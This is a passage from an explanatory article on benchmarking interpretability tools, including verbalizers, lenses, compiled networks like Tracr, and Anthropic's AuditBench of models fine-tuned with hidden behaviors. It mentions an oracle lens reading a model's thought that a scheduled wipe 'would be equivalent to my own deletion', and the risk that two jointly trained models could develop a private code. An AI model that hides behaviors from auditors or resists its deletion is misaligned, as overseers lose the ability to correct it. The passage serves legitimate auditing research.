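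Using a different method for the swap solves the problem only if the two methods are different enough. The builder's probe comes from averaged activations, as a template lens does, so both are likely to fail on many of the same prompts. A swap that copies a whole activation from another prompt, as in the test with the honey bee, doesn't depend on any method's estimate of a direction. This is safer when the benchmark compares several kinds of method, although it also copies everything else in the activation.

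### When the method can work out the answer itself

Methods that write descriptions can make the opposite error, because a verbalizer may infer the spider from "spins webs" whether or not the model being studied did. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) try to improve models that answer questions about another model's activations. They say that *text inversion*, or recovering the text from the activations, makes such methods hard to evaluate, and they also list hallucination and vagueness as problems. Their training changes, which included feeding in activations from more layers, made these models noticeably better to work with but only marginally more capable.

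The basic control is the text-only baseline that Li and colleagues used, in which the verbalizing model sees the prompt but no activations. Two-hop prompts especially need it because each description is written to identify one thing, which a model may be able to name from the text alone. Suppose a verbalizer names the intermediate on 112 of the 118 prompts that passed the swap test and 47 of the 50 that failed, while a text-only baseline names it on 116 and 49. The verbalizer names the intermediate more often than the lens, which found 94 and 7, but no more often than the baseline. Its success rate is also almost the same in both groups, while the lens's rate falls from 80 to 14 percent, which is some evidence that the lens responds to what the model does with the prompt.

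In a more demanding test, the builder first edits the activations, using an independent method to replace "spider" with "ant", and checks that the model now answers 6. The builder then gives the edited activations to the verbalizer. They still contain traces of "spins webs", so a verbalizer that relies on the text should output "spider", while one that describes the intermediate the model is using should output "ant".

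Another way is to fine-tune only the first model on an invented fact, such as Nadia's favorite animal, and ask how many legs that animal has. With 100 possible animals, a text-only baseline should name the right one about 1 percent of the time. The verbalizer can't be given the same training, or it will have learned the fact too, but it then has to interpret activations from a model unlike itself. Li and colleagues trained one verbalizer on a different model's activations and concluded that this approach needs more work.

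Longer outputs also have more chances to be right. Gurnee and colleagues built an *oracle lens* that writes short phrases instead of ranking words. In their examples, it wrote ten four-token phrases for each activation. For a buggy program, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake more clearly than any single word could. A person or a model has to judge whether such a phrase names the intermediate, and pass@k no longer applies directly. The text-only baseline should produce the same amount of text, and graders shouldn't know which answers came from activations.

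The oracle lens has some protection against invented content. A second model turns each phrase back into a vector, and the oracle is rewarded when a combination of those vectors comes close to the original activation. The researchers train and freeze the second model beforehand, so the two can't develop a private code. They suspect that this reduces confabulation compared with methods that train both models together. The tradeoff is a less complete description, since the phrases account for 31 percent of the variation in the activations on average.

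Some of the oracle lens's outputs also go beyond predicting the next words. In a test scenario where an AI system reads an email about its scheduled wipe, the lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the email's timestamp. When the model continued from the same position, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". But a capable reader could have reached the same thought from the email alone, so the example still needs a text-only baseline.

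### Networks built to contain the intermediate

All these scores depend on indirect evidence about what the model did. Researchers can avoid this by building a network whose intermediate step they know and using it as a *positive control*, a case where a working method should succeed.

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs gives, at each position, the share of the letters so far that are x. For "x a b x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An early layer computes the intermediate step, marking each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, and a later layer averages the marks. The compiler determines which part of the residual stream holds the marks, so if a method for finding variables can't find them, the method is at fault.

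This control works poorly for lenses that produce words. The compiled network's unembedding reads only the part of the residual stream that holds the program's output, so the logit lens can't show a variable stored anywhere else. The Jacobian lens measures what an activation makes the network output, and this network never outputs the marks by name. A control for these lenses needs a network that can also output the intermediate step. For example, a small network could learn to complete "The animal that spins webs is the" as well as answer the question about legs.

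Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in how they store variables. Tracr gives each variable a separate space, whereas trained models seem to pack many concepts into overlapping directions. A method can therefore succeed on a Tracr network but fail on a language model, where the variable is much harder to find.

InterpBench, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), gives up some of this certainty for more natural weights. Its networks learn by gradient descent, with interchange interventions that push chosen parts to behave like the variables of a program. Training also penalizes any effect of the other parts on the output. The resulting networks look more like ordinary trained ones, but they are still small and do narrow tasks. Training also pushes each variable into a place the researchers chose, and a language model may not keep its variables so separate.

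Anthropic's *AuditBench* provides ground truth in a more realistic setting. It consists of 56 language models, each fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Anthropic tested how well an AI agent could discover these behaviors with each of 13 sets of tools. The designers know what each model learned to do, but not which intermediate steps it uses on a given prompt, so the benchmark can't replace prompts with a known intermediate step, like the spider prompt.

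It does measure whether a correct readout helps anyone, which those prompts leave out. Tools that look inside the model helped mainly with the easier targets. The most effective tools overall only had another model write varied prompts for the target. Even tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to improve the agent's results, because the agent might underuse them, fail to separate the evidence from the noise, or fail to turn it into a correct hypothesis.
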